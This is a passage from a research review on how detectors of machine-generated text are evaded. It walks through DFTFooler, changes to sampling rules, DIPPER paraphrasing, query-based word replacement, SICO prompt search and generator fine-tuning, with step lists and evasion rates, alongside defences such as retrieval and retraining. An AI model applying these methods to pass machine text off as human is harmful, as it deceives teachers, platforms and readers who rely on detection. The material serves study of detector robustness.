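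| Detector | Own test set | AI-Writer (news) | ArticleForge (news) | Kafkai (marketing etc.) | Reddit bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR with GPT-2 | 98.5 | 1.6 | 44.1 | 1.0 | 61.5 |
| GLTR with BERT | 79.6 | 64.8 | 85.6 | 41.4 | 83.4 |
| BERT | 88.8 | 28.8 | 19.7 | 65.9 | 14.1 |
| Grover | 87.1 | 87.6 | 76.9 | – | – |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 92.1 | 87.4 | – | – |
| FAST | 87.0 | 94.9 | 88.5 | – | – |

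The detector with the best score on its own test set failed almost completely on two of the four web collections, even without an attack. After Pu and colleagues fine-tuned the BERT detector on only ten human and ten machine texts from ArticleForge, its F1 on ArticleForge texts rose from 19.7% to 85.3%.

### Changing how the generator picks words

An attacker can deliberately produce the kind of new text that sometimes defeats a detector by accident. Pu and colleagues kept the same generators and changed only the sampling rule. They accepted a setting only if an automatic score of language quality fell by no more than 5%.

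GLTR with GPT-2 was trained on text sampled with k = 40 and a temperature of 0.7. Its recall fell from 98.1% to about 2% when the generator switched to nucleus sampling with p = 0.98. This is probably because the training text came from the same GPT-2 model that GLTR used for scoring, so it contained almost no words that GLTR ranked below 40th. The classifier could rely on their absence until nucleus sampling allowed the generator to choose them. Grover's recall fell from 91.1% to 58.7% when the generator sampled without excluding any improbable tokens.

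Mitchell and colleagues later described the same effect, noting that cutting off improbable tokens raises the average log-probability of machine text, which generally makes the text easier to detect.

Even the way a text began affected the BERT detector's recall. The detector was trained on texts that the generator had continued from one given token, and its recall fell from 86.0% to 44.9% when the generator started without one.

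### DFTFooler

Pu and colleagues also wrote an attack for finished texts, DFTFooler. It sends no queries to the detector, which they considered more practical than an attack that needs many. It needs only a publicly available language model:

1. Run the language model over the machine text and find the ten words that it predicts most confidently, skipping function words.
2. Collect synonyms for each word, using checks on grammar and meaning adapted from TextFooler.
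3. Insert the synonym that the language model finds least probable, provided its probability is below 1%. If no synonym qualifies, leave the word alone.

A made-up ten-word sentence shows why the attack picks predictable words. Suppose the simplest likelihood detector labels a text as machine-written if the text's average log-probability is above −2.5.

| Word | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
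| The | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| storm | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| caused | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| severe | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| damage | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| to | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| homes | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| along | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| the | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| coast | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The logarithms add up to −19.62, so the average is −1.96 and the verdict is "machine". If "harm" replaces "damage" and "shoreline" replaces "coast", and each new word has a probability of 0.005 (a logarithm of −5.30), the total falls to −29.02 and the average to −2.90, so the verdict becomes "human". Replacing "damage" alone would lower the average only to −2.44, just short of the threshold.

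Suppose the attacker had instead replaced "storm" and "severe" with words of probability 0.005. Those two words were already improbable, so the average would have fallen only to −2.26. (In a real text, each replacement would also change the probabilities of the words after it.)

Each replacement lowers the average less in a longer text. Ten such replacements in a 400-word article would lower it by only about 0.12, which would change the verdict only if the article was already close to the threshold.

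For each detector, Pu and colleagues tested DFTFooler on 1,000 machine-generated articles that the detector had caught. The table shows the share that evaded detection after DFTFooler's changes, and the share that did so when random words were replaced with synonyms instead. It also repeats the results of the sampling test, using the most damaging sampling rule for each detector. All figures are percentages.

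| Detector | Recall before | Recall after change of sampling | Evaded by DFTFooler | Evaded by random synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR with GPT-2 | 98.1 | 2.4 | 91.3 | 61.6 |
| GLTR with BERT | 80.6 | 8.1 | 44.7 | 32.9 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 74.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Grover | 91.1 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 30.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.7 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 26.5 |
| FAST | 90.4 | 81.6 | 24.9 | 14.9 |

Against Grover and RoBERTa, choosing predictable words succeeded about twice as often as choosing random synonyms. TextFooler, which unlike these methods queries the detector, evaded four of the six detectors at least 99% of the time.

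How much DFTFooler degrades the text is less certain. The average quality score of Grover's articles fell from 0.73 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Pu and colleagues used no human readers. DFTFooler's checks on meaning resemble TextFooler's, which human judges had found too loose. From the synonyms that pass these checks, DFTFooler picks the least expected one.

### Why FAST held up best

FAST lost the least recall when the sampling changed and had the highest F1 on web news. Only the BERT detector resisted DFTFooler better than FAST, but it failed badly on web text.

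FAST links the names in a text into a network, within and across sentences, and looks for the inconsistent mentions that generators of the time tended to produce. To test whether this network accounted for FAST's results, Pu and colleagues reduced FAST to the network and RoBERTa. On text sampled without a cut-off, the reduced version had a recall of 80.1%, close to the full version's 81.6%, while RoBERTa alone had 71.5%. DFTFooler also evaded the reduced version less often than the full one.

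A synonym attack leaves most names in place, and a new sampling rule doesn't make the generator better at keeping track of them. But FAST's advantage depends on generators losing track of names, so it should shrink as models improve. It also offered almost no protection against an attacker who could query the detector, since TextFooler evaded FAST 99% of the time.

The 2022 survey *Machine Generated Text* describes making detectors more robust in another way, by also giving a neural detector statistical features of the text. In the experiment it reports, the attacked texts that still evaded the detector were of lower quality.

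Pu and colleagues fine-tuned the RoBERTa detector on 500 articles altered by DFTFooler, which cut the attack's success rate on another 500 from 51.4% to 1.6%. They warn that a defender would have to retrain the detector for every new attack.

### What became of these attacks

DFTFooler did less damage to a later detector. *Deciphering Textual Authenticity* (2024) tested the attack with up to ten replacements per text, and the detector's F1 fell by 6.1 points.

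Researchers also began to test many attacks in a single study. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024) compares eight detectors under twelve attacks, including simple edits, and *WaveDetect* (2026) tests a new detector against eleven attacks, from character noise to rewriting. In 2024, researchers also ran larger tests devoted to homoglyphs.

Character tricks still appear in benchmarks. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a detector based on plain log-probability had an AUROC of 0.34 on texts with altered characters or encodings. As with Wolff and Wolff's word ranks, the attacked machine text usually looked less machine-like than human text. Two RoBERTa detectors scored 0.46 and 0.44, but they did about as badly under most other attacks, so the altered characters may not be the cause of their low scores.

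The sampling attack has stayed effective for longer, at least against likelihood detectors. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, 2025) generated text with a small Llama model under 37 sampling settings. The AUROC of the Binoculars detector fell from 0.99 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.02 at 1.1. A mild penalty on repeated words also cut the AUROC, to 0.07.

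Much of the text generated at high temperatures was nonsense, as GLTR's developers had predicted. Three other settings produced text with a vocabulary about as varied as human writers use, and Binoculars still had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 on that text. Those figures better show what an attacker could gain while keeping the text readable.

Dubois and colleagues found that a RoBERTa detector did far better when they fine-tuned it on a mixture of all the settings, reaching at least 95% accuracy on each. Its average accuracy fell to 72% when they replaced the human-written news articles in the test with ones from another source.

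## 2023: paraphrasing, prompting and the claim of a research gap

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, GPTZero and DetectGPT came out in response, as Krishna, Song and colleagues note in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). OpenAI also released a classifier, fine-tuned on text from 34 language models, but withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. By October, Yang and colleagues could list eight popular detection tools, several of them free. People had gained nothing by evading a research program like Grover, but a student could now avoid a misconduct charge by getting an essay past GPTZero.

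The year's attacks began with the look-alike letters that Liang and colleagues tried in February. In March, two groups working independently turned to paraphrasing.

### A paraphraser trained on novels

Paraphrasing interferes with several kinds of detector at once. It replaces words the generator was likely to choose with others, which misleads likelihood detectors, and green tokens with tokens that may be red, which weakens a watermark. Most paraphrasers then handled one sentence at a time, but Krishna and colleagues wanted one that could rewrite whole paragraphs and let the user choose how much to change.

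They built it from foreign novels that exist in several English translations. Two translators' versions of the same paragraph have the same meaning in different words, so each pair is a ready-made paraphrase. The training worked as follows:

1. Match the sentences of one translation with those of the other.
2. Take a few sentences from one version as the target and the matching sentences from the other as the input, and shuffle the input's order.
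3. Measure how much the two differ in wording and in order, and attach these two numbers to the input.
4. Train the model to produce the target from the input, the two numbers and the surrounding text.

The result, DIPPER, has 11 billion parameters and was trained on 6.3 million pairs. Users set the two numbers to choose a light or heavy rewrite.

Krishna and colleagues had language models continue Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens, then rewrote each text once with DIPPER, without querying any detector. The table shows the percentage of machine-generated texts detected at a 1% false positive rate, before and after the heaviest rewrite.

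| Detector | GPT-2 text | Rewritten | GPT-3.5 text | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark test | 100.0 | 57.2 | – | – |
| DetectGPT | 70.3 | 4.6 | 0 | – |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6 | 14.8 | 30.0 | 15.6 |
| GPTZero | 13.9 | 1.2 | 7.1 | 1.8 |

The fall from 70.3% to 4.6% became the best-known result, but it was measured on text from a 2019 model. On GPT-3.5 text, DetectGPT detected nothing at this threshold even before the attack. OpenAI's classifier held up better on long-form question answering, where it detected 40.5% of GPT-3.5's original answers and 38.1% of the heavily rewritten ones.

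Judging by an automatic similarity score, the meaning mostly survived. Even after the heaviest rewrite, 94.3% of the GPT-2 texts and 88.4% of the GPT-3.5 texts scored as closer to their originals than two human translations of the same text typically are to each other.

### Searching a store of past outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed retrieval as a defence against paraphrasing. They tested it on two stores, each with 15 million generated passages, using 2,000 paraphrased passages as queries. At 1% FPR, retrieval detected 97.3% of the paraphrases in the store of book-like text and 80.4% in the store of Wikipedia-like text. With only a million passages in each store, the figures were 98.3% and 90.0%.

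BM25, an old keyword-matching method, worked better than comparing vectors that represent meaning. On heavily rewritten GPT-2 answers, with a store of 3,000 texts, BM25 found 97.8% and the vector method 87.7%. Names and technical terms probably survive even a heavy paraphrase, and a keyword search can match them. The search found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when passages were only 20 tokens long, and its success rate levelled off at around 50 tokens.

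Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing ChatGPT's output would take only 5 terabytes a month, so cost was not the main obstacle. But a public search service could leak information about what other users had generated.

The other group from March, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), attacked the store with repeated paraphrasing. In a later version of *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, they fed DIPPER's output back into DIPPER up to five times. Retrieval still detected almost all the text after one round, but its accuracy dropped below about 60% after five. At a 1% false positive rate, the same treatment cut detection of a watermark from 99.8% to below 20%.

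Paraphrasing a text repeatedly loses some of its meaning. Human raters gave 70% of the DIPPER paraphrases one of the top two marks on a five-point scale for preserving content, and 89% for grammar or quality. A spammer could accept the loss of meaning, but a student would want to check the essay before handing it in.

Trained detectors resisted paraphrasing better. In Sadasivan and colleagues' test, OpenAI's RoBERTa detector caught all the GPT-2 texts at 1% FPR, and about 92% of them after a smaller paraphraser rewrote them once. When the attacker generated ten paraphrases of each text, queried the detector with all of them and kept the one that best evaded it, the detector still caught 80%.

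### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that detection must fail as language models improve, whatever method the detector uses. Their argument rests on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

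A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts, so the gap between its TPR and its FPR can't exceed TV:

$$\text{TPR} \leq \min(\text{FPR} + \text{TV},\; 1)$$

AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, so integrating this limit gives a ceiling for any detector:

$$\text{AUROC} \leq \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

If TV is 0.2, the highest possible ROC curve starts at a TPR of 0.2, rises in a straight line to 1 at an FPR of 0.8, and then stays flat. The area under the sloping part is 0.48 (an average height of 0.6 times a width of 0.8), and the flat part adds 0.2. No detector can therefore exceed an AUROC of 0.68, or catch more than 21% of the machine texts at an FPR of 1%.

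The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is about whether the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text is small or will become small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models imitate human text more closely. They support this with an experiment on artificial sequences of three tokens, where larger networks came closer to the true distribution, and with estimates for GPT-2, where TV fell as the model grew. Neither experiment covers chat models, which are trained to be helpful as well as to imitate text.

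The same inequality can also be used to estimate TV from a detector's results. In Desai and colleagues' test, Pangram caught 96.7% of the machine-generated text with no false alarms, which implies a TV of about 0.96 or more for that collection. So as of 2026, ordinary output from language models is still far from human text by this measure. But the bound also applies to text that an attacker has altered, or to a model that an attacker has trained to imitate people, and TV could be much smaller in those cases.

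Krishna and colleagues objected that the proof doesn't apply to retrieval, because searching for a stored text doesn't depend on how human the text seems. Their objection is compatible with the theorem, since a provider can keep a list of the exact texts its model wrote, and a person is very unlikely to write one of them by chance.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, answered in April that a detector may have more than one text to judge. If someone runs a social media account with a language model, a detector can examine hundreds of posts together. For n independent texts from the same source, the total variation distance grows towards 1:

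$$\text{TV}_n = 1 - e^{-nI + o(n)}$$

Here I measures how distinguishable the two distributions are, and o(n) is a term that matters less and less as n grows. If TV for a single text is δ, the number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of ε is at least of the order of

$$n \sim \frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

Halving the distance therefore requires about four times as many texts.

Suppose, for example, that machine and human posts differ only in that 55% of machine posts contain a certain phrase, against 45% of human posts. TV is 0.1, and one post gives almost no evidence of its source. In 100 posts, a machine account would use the phrase about 55 times and a human account about 45 times, each with a standard deviation of about 5. Classifying accounts by this count gives an AUROC of about 0.92. With 400 posts, the expected counts are 220 and 180, the standard deviation is about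 10, and the AUROC is above 0.99.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. A simple word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 with one passage and 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably helped. In another test, paraphrasing lowered a trained detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still improved as the passages got longer.

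The reply is convincing for accounts with many posts. But a teacher often has only one essay to judge, and a student who used ChatGPT for that essay may have written all the earlier ones without it. The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* covers both results, which don't contradict each other.

### Replacing words with a chatbot's help

A paraphrasing attack needs a paraphraser that no detector covers. If the paraphraser's provider also watermarks its output, for example, the rewritten text carries a new watermark. In *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues therefore study a harder case, in which a detector also covers the model used to carry out the attack.

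In their word-replacement attack, the helper model suggests substitutes that suit the context, and the attacker replaces at most 20% of the words. The version without queries picks words at random, except against a watermark, where it picks the words that were hardest to predict. The watermark's slight preference for green tokens has the most influence on these words, because the generator had many plausible choices. The version with queries uses the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, with a population of 10 and about 70 queries per text.

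The results depended on the kind of detector. On GPT-2's continuations of news stories, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.26 without queries and to 0.04 with them. A comparable DIPPER rewrite lowered it to 0.35. On ChatGPT's continuations, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.56 before any attack, barely above chance. Against a watermark on GPT-2's text, replacing words cut the detection rate from 96% to 35% at 1% FPR.

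OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, which had been trained on GPT-2 text, was much harder to evade. Of the texts it had detected, only 2% evaded it after random replacement and 4% after DIPPER, but 68% did after the genetic search, which queried the detector. Attacks on a detector trained on its generator's text therefore rarely worked without queries.

Shi and colleagues also tried to evade detection by changing the generator's instructions. They asked ChatGPT to imitate the style of a reference passage and searched for the instruction and passage that worked best against OpenAI's classifier. The search used 50 training examples and ran for five rounds. In each round, they tried ChatGPT's least detectable outputs as new reference passages and had ChatGPT reword the instruction. They rejected a candidate if the output copied too many words from the passage. Once the search ends, the attacker can reuse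 the prompt for every text without querying the classifier again.

The table shows how OpenAI's classifier performed on ChatGPT's text, with 100 examples per task. The detection rates use a fixed threshold of 0.9 on the classifier's score.

| Attack | AUROC, news | Caught, news | AUROC, answers | Caught, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 30% | 0.87 | 54% |
| Paraphrase by ChatGPT | 0.80 | 14% | 0.76 | 27% |
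| Words replaced, no queries | 0.70 | 2% | 0.59 | 2% |
| Words replaced, with queries | 0.43 | 0% | 0.32 | 0% |
| Searched prompt | 0.55 | 5% | 0.67 | 21% |

Human raters scored 20 texts per method and task for fluency and plausibility on a scale from 1 to 3. On the news task, fluency fell from 2.79 to 2.49 after the query-based replacement and to 2.67 with the searched prompt. Neither scale measures whether the text kept its meaning. In one example, "cable providers" became "Cablegram providers". In another, a statement that breast cancer most often spreads to bone became a statement about bone cancer. Word replacement could still change the meaning of a text, a problem that human judges had already found in TextFooler.

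### A prompt for one dollar

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can be Guided to Evade AI-Generated Text Detection*, searched for prompts in a more elaborate way. Their method, SICO, fills the prompt with examples of text that a detector takes for human. It needs a surrogate detector to guide the search, but never queries the real target:

1. GPT-3.5 compares eight human answers with eight machine answers to the same tasks and describes what is distinctive about the human ones.
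2. It rewrites the eight machine answers to fit that description, and these become the examples in the prompt.
3. The search replaces words or sentences in the examples, choosing the options that the surrogate rates least likely to be machine text.
4. GPT-3.5 uses the new prompt on 32 other tasks. The search keeps the prompt only if it raises the utility

$$U(p) = 1 - \frac{1}{32}\sum_{x} P(\text{machine} \mid \text{output for } x)$$

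where P is the surrogate's estimate.

The last two steps run six times, alternating between words and sentences. The whole procedure uses 40 human texts and costs about a dollar. An attacker can use the finished prompt to write new text or to rewrite existing text.

Lu and colleagues tested SICO against six detectors on three tasks. The table gives AUROC on Wikipedia-style passages, with SICO used to rewrite them. The surrogate was the GPT-3.5 detector in the first row. The log-rank detector uses the average rank of a passage's words among a model's predictions.

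| Detector | No attack | DIPPER | SICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 detector (surrogate) | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| GPTZero | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| DetectGPT | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Log-rank | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.15 |

DIPPER's rewrites made the text easier for the GPT-2 detector to catch. A paraphraser is itself a language model, and a trained detector may recognise its style.

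Much of the attack's effect came from the optimized examples. Putting human-written answers in the prompt instead raised the average AUROC of three detectors slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. Without the step that replaces words and sentences, the average was about 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the full method. The attack also transferred when GPTZero or DetectGPT served as the surrogate.

SICO preserved the quality of the text better than word replacement did. Its text scored within 0.1 points of human writing on a five-point readability scale. When SICO wrote answers to questions directly, three annotators judged 14% of them to be machine-written, compared with 52% of ordinary GPT-3.5 answers and 13% of human ones.

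As a defence, Lu and colleagues trained a second detector on 5,000 SICO texts and 5,000 human texts and took the higher of the two detectors' scores. This raised the GPT-2 detector's AUROC on the SICO rewrites from 0.33 to 0.76, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary machine text. They also suggest that defenders have the advantage because they can restrict access to their detectors. SICO's results weaken that argument, since prompts found with a single surrogate detector also worked against five others.

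### What the survey said

This was the state of research when Yang and colleagues posted their survey in October 2023. Their section on attacks covers paraphrasing attacks, adversarial attacks and prompt attacks separately. They write that "there has been little work specifically addressing adversarial attacks on detectors" and propose two kinds for further study.

One attack uses adversarial examples, which are texts changed slightly to fool the detector while a reader notices little. The survey mentions adding or removing words and characters, using synonyms, reordering words and adding irrelevant content. The other attack is model inversion, in which the attacker sends carefully chosen queries to a detector and uses the answers to infer its workings, architecture or training data, which could then help with a stronger attack. Much of this broad definition covers what security researchers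 usually call model extraction.

Yang and colleagues also say that prompt attacks have received limited attention, though they cite more work on these than under adversarial attacks. Besides Shi and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, they cite Kumarage and colleagues, who trained a "soft prompt" (a set of numbers fed to the model in place of words) and transferred it from one model to another. They also cite *Counter Turing Test CT^2* (2023), a benchmark that tests six detection methods against a set of evasion techniques and finds almost all of the methods fragile.

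The survey's three headings partly create the gap, because classing word replacement as paraphrasing makes adversarial attacks look rarer than they were. The survey cites Shi and colleagues under all three: as a simple paraphrasing attack because they replace words, as an example of subtle changes that fool detectors, and as a prompt attack. In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues had used the same technique, replacing words with synonyms to change a classifier's verdict, and the survey cites that work as a typical adversarial attack.

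Yang and colleagues published the survey in November 2024 in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. In the abstract of that version, they call for defences against various attacks but neither repeat nor withdraw the remark. The remark is best read as a judgement about October 2023.

### The attacks that already existed

*Adversarial Robustness Of Neural-statistical Features In Detection Of Generative Transformers* had already made this complaint in 2022, noting "minimal analysis" of how detectors withstand adversarial attacks, and then tested some. In December of that year, *A Mutation-based Text Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Applications* applied small, controlled edits to text and found a significant flaw in OpenAI's RoBERTa detector.

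The table lists all the attacks on detectors described so far that predate November 2023. The last column gives the heading, if any, under which the survey's section on attacks cites each one.

| Date | Work | What the attacker changes | Heading in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Wolff and Wolff | Look-alike letters, misspellings | None |
| 2020 | Bhat and Parthasarathy | Sentence length, contractions, layout | None |
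| 2022 | *Adversarial Robustness Of Neural-statistical Features In Detection Of Generative Transformers* | Text, with adversarial attacks | None |
| 2022 | Pu and colleagues | Sampling rule, predictable words | None |
| December 2022 | *A Mutation-based Text Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Applications* | Small, controlled edits | None |
| 2023 | Ji and colleagues | Single words, whole sentences | None |
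| February 2023 | Liang and colleagues | Look-alike letters, deleted words | None |
| March 2023 | Krishna and colleagues | Whole text, by paraphrasing | Paraphrasing |
| March 2023 | Sadasivan and colleagues | Whole text, by paraphrasing | None |
| May 2023 | Lu and colleagues | Prompt | Prompt |
| 2023 | Shi and colleagues | Words, prompt | All three |
| 2023 | Kumarage and colleagues | Soft prompt | Prompt |
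| October 2023 | *Counter Turing Test CT^2* | Several techniques | Prompt |

Eight of these thirteen works include adversarial examples as the survey defines them, but its section on attacks cites only one of the eight. Taken literally, the survey's claim of a research gap understates what researchers had done, though Yang and colleagues warn that their search may have missed some work.

The claim of a research gap looks stronger given which detectors the eight works attacked. Seven date from before ChatGPT or attacked detectors built for earlier models such as GPT-2 and Grover. Only Shi and colleagues had edited the words of a finished text to get it past a detector made for ChatGPT's output. Eight works in four years is also few compared with the 16 attacks on ordinary text models that TextAttack had collected by 2020.

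The survey's claim of a research gap was better supported for model inversion, since none of the thirteen works tried to reconstruct a detector from its outputs. Sadasivan and colleagues came closest when they inferred part of a watermark's green lists to forge the watermark, but they did so by querying the generating model, not the detector, a million times.

The survey's headings also left out attacks that retrain the generator. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, presented at NeurIPS in late 2023, describes fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to evade OpenAI's RoBERTa detector. Less than a day of training cut the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.62, while the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) on ordinary web text rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. When perplexity was allowed to reach 9.9, the AUROC fell to 0.30. The fine-tuning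 also helped the model evade detectors that were not used in training.

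## Why detectors drew so few attacks

Yang and colleagues did not explain why there were so few attacks on detectors. Other researchers have mentioned possible reasons in passing, and the publication record suggests more. Any explanation has to fit the number and timing of the attacks that appeared.

### Counting the attacks

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of attacks on detectors. The rough count below starts with the thirteen early works that Yang and colleagues either cited or missed. It adds two earlier attacks listed in *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the public benchmark. Gagiano and colleagues (2021) used look-alike letters, and Cai and Cui (2023) inserted spaces.

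| Period | Works that attack detectors |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 |
| 2021 | 1 |
| 2022 | 3 |
| January to October 2023 | 9 |

A wider search would find more, so the trend is more reliable than the totals.

For ordinary text models, the nearest equivalent is the TextAttack library, with 16 attacks from 2017 to 2020. That total and the fifteen works on detectors, also from a four-year period, measure different things. TextAttack's developers picked 16 attacks to reimplement from a larger literature. The fifteen works include any attempt to fool a detector, even one as simple as splitting long sentences.

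### A new target

Six of the fifteen works appeared in the three years before 2023, or one every six months. The other nine appeared in the next ten months, or almost one a month. Yang and colleagues posted their survey eleven months after ChatGPT's release, which left time for roughly one round of research.

This explanation is inferred from dates, not from anything researchers wrote about their motives. Researchers could have attacked detectors before ChatGPT, since GLTR, Grover and OpenAI's GPT-2 detector all date from 2019. But ChatGPT increased the number of people who had something to gain from evading a detector.

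Newness alone does not seem to explain why there were so few attacks, because papers were still reporting a gap in 2024 and 2025. *Humanizing Machine-Generated Content* (Zhou, He and Sun, 2024) described research on small adversarial changes as limited in April 2024, and *AuthorMist* (2025) called the evasion of detectors underexplored in March 2025. Both papers introduce an attack, which gave the researchers a reason to stress the gap. By October 2026, *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) described word substitution as an established family of attacks on detectors.

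### Cheap attacks that already worked

Pu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an attacker could fool existing detectors with methods that were much simpler and took far fewer resources than TextFooler, which repeatedly queries the target model to find synonyms that mislead it. Changing only the generator's sampling rule had cut one detector's recall from 98% to 2%.

Dugan and colleagues later found that penalizing repeated words during generation reduced detectors' accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. At a threshold that flagged 5% of human texts, the detector Binoculars caught all the news articles that GPT-4 wrote by always choosing its most probable token. It caught 0.1% of those that Mistral, a smaller model, wrote by sampling freely with the penalty. Nobody had edited these articles or tried to fool Binoculars. Researchers have little reason to build an elaborate attack on a detector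 that an ordinary setting can defeat.

*Stumbling Blocks* doesn't support this explanation, although it tests only non-adversarial attacks and calls them "less costly and under-explored". The phrase means that the less costly attacks were the neglected ones. The paper describes adversarial attacks as a powerful way to test a classifier, and leaves them out mainly because of access, since a real attacker rarely knows which detector is in use.

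The results also contradict the idea that optimised attacks had little to add. Simpler attacks often failed against trained detectors. In Shi and colleagues' test, replacing words at random got only 2% of GPT-2 texts past OpenAI's detector, while using queries to choose the replacements got 68% past it. *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained several detectors and tested them on texts rewritten by the paraphraser DIPPER. More than 80% of the rewritten Grover news articles evaded the detectors, but fewer than 40% of the texts from the other three datasets did.

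So cheap attacks can explain why few people built optimised attacks on likelihood detectors, but not why few built them for trained ones.

Even against likelihood detectors, one well-known, easy attack has lost most of its effect. Shill and Nandi tested a single DIPPER rewrite on nine detectors in 2026. At 1% FPR, Binoculars caught 74% of the machine texts before the rewrite and 68% after it. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the figure to 30%. The synonyms had much less effect on two trained detectors, although those had caught less than a quarter of the texts before the attack.

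### The price of queries

Pu and colleagues gave reasons for avoiding attacks that query the detector. The detector may have no public interface, and its owner may notice a suspicious series of queries. An attacker could practise on a surrogate detector, but attacks that work on it may not work on the real one.

Access to detectors was uneven in 2023. Only four of the eight tools on Yang and colleagues' list offered an API, an interface that lets a program submit texts automatically. But researchers could still query some tools without one. Meng and colleagues attacked Scribbr, a detection service that had no API, so they wrote a script that operated its free web page and collected 2,000 results.

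Meng and colleagues also found that TextFooler needed 500 to 700 queries per text against a detector, which they considered impractical outside the laboratory. They paid $10.10 to submit 2,000 short texts to Sapling, a commercial detector, or about half a cent each. At that rate, running TextFooler on one short text would cost about $2.50 to $3.50.

Longer texts cost more to attack. In 2023, Originality.ai charged one cent per 100 words, according to Yang and colleagues. Checking a 750-word essay once cost 7.5 cents, so an attack that needed 500 to 700 checks would have cost $37.50 to $52.50. The true price would probably have been higher, because TextFooler tests the importance of each word and so needs more checks for longer texts. A student facing a misconduct charge might pay that for one essay, but a research team attacking a thousand essays would have needed about $45,000.

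Queries to DetectGPT, the main academic detector of 2023, are slow because the scoring model must evaluate a hundred rewordings of the text each time. An attack that makes 600 queries would need some 60,000 evaluations for a single text. Fast-DetectGPT, which is much faster, appeared only in the month of the survey.

These costs influenced how researchers designed their tests. In RAID, Dugan and colleagues assumed that an attacker has exactly one query and knows nothing about the detector, much like a student who hands in an essay once. This assumption rules out any search guided by the detector's answers, so all eleven attacks in RAID work without queries.

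But the price of queries mainly protected commercial detectors, and it can't explain why so few researchers attacked detectors they could run themselves. Anyone could download OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and query it as often as their hardware allowed. Researchers had already run sentiment classifiers on their own machines and published many attacks on them, which needed just as many queries (TextFooler used 1,134 per film review).

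### What counts as a machine text

An attack on a sentiment classifier must preserve the text's sentiment, which depends on the words. Researchers therefore allowed only small changes and argued about whether "lanky" could replace "emaciated".

The label "machine text" depends on who produced the words. A program can rewrite a machine text from beginning to end, and the result is still machine text. Suppose ChatGPT writes the sentence "The acting is wooden and the plot makes no sense", and a program then produces one of these versions:

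| New version | As an attack on a sentiment classifier | As an attack on a detector |
|---|---|---|
| "The acting is stiff and the plot makes no sense." | Valid, because the review is still negative | Valid, because a machine still wrote it |
| "Nobody in this can act, and I lost track of the story in twenty minutes." | Still negative, but most attacks would rule out so large a change | Valid |
| "The acting is superb and the plot makes perfect sense." | Invalid, because the review is now positive | Still machine text, but useless to someone who wanted a bad review |

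An attacker trying to fool a detector doesn't need tiny, imperceptible edits to keep the text's label correct. The text has to stay useful, but an ordinary paraphraser can often manage that. Much of the technique that researchers had developed for attacking classifiers was for keeping edits small, so attacks on detectors didn't need it.

This argument is an inference, and it explains the kind of attack people chose better than it explains the number of attacks. The record fits it fairly well. *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2024) reports that by early 2024, paraphrasing was the most popular way to disguise machine text from detectors. But some researchers kept the old restriction. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the altered text stays within a small distance of the original.

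There can be good reasons to limit the changes to a text. Meng and colleagues object that paraphrasers make large changes that the user can't control and may lose key details. Someone disguising a technical report might well prefer a few changed words to a fluent rewrite with a wrong number in it. The limit then protects the content, and the text's correct label would be the same without it.

The label becomes uncertain when a person does the rewriting. If a student, not a program, had turned the wooden acting into "Nobody in this can act", the words would be the same, but it would no longer be obvious who wrote them. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by counting text as machine-written only if it had no significant modifications. They observed that researchers class a revised text as human or machine depending on the extent and purpose of the changes.

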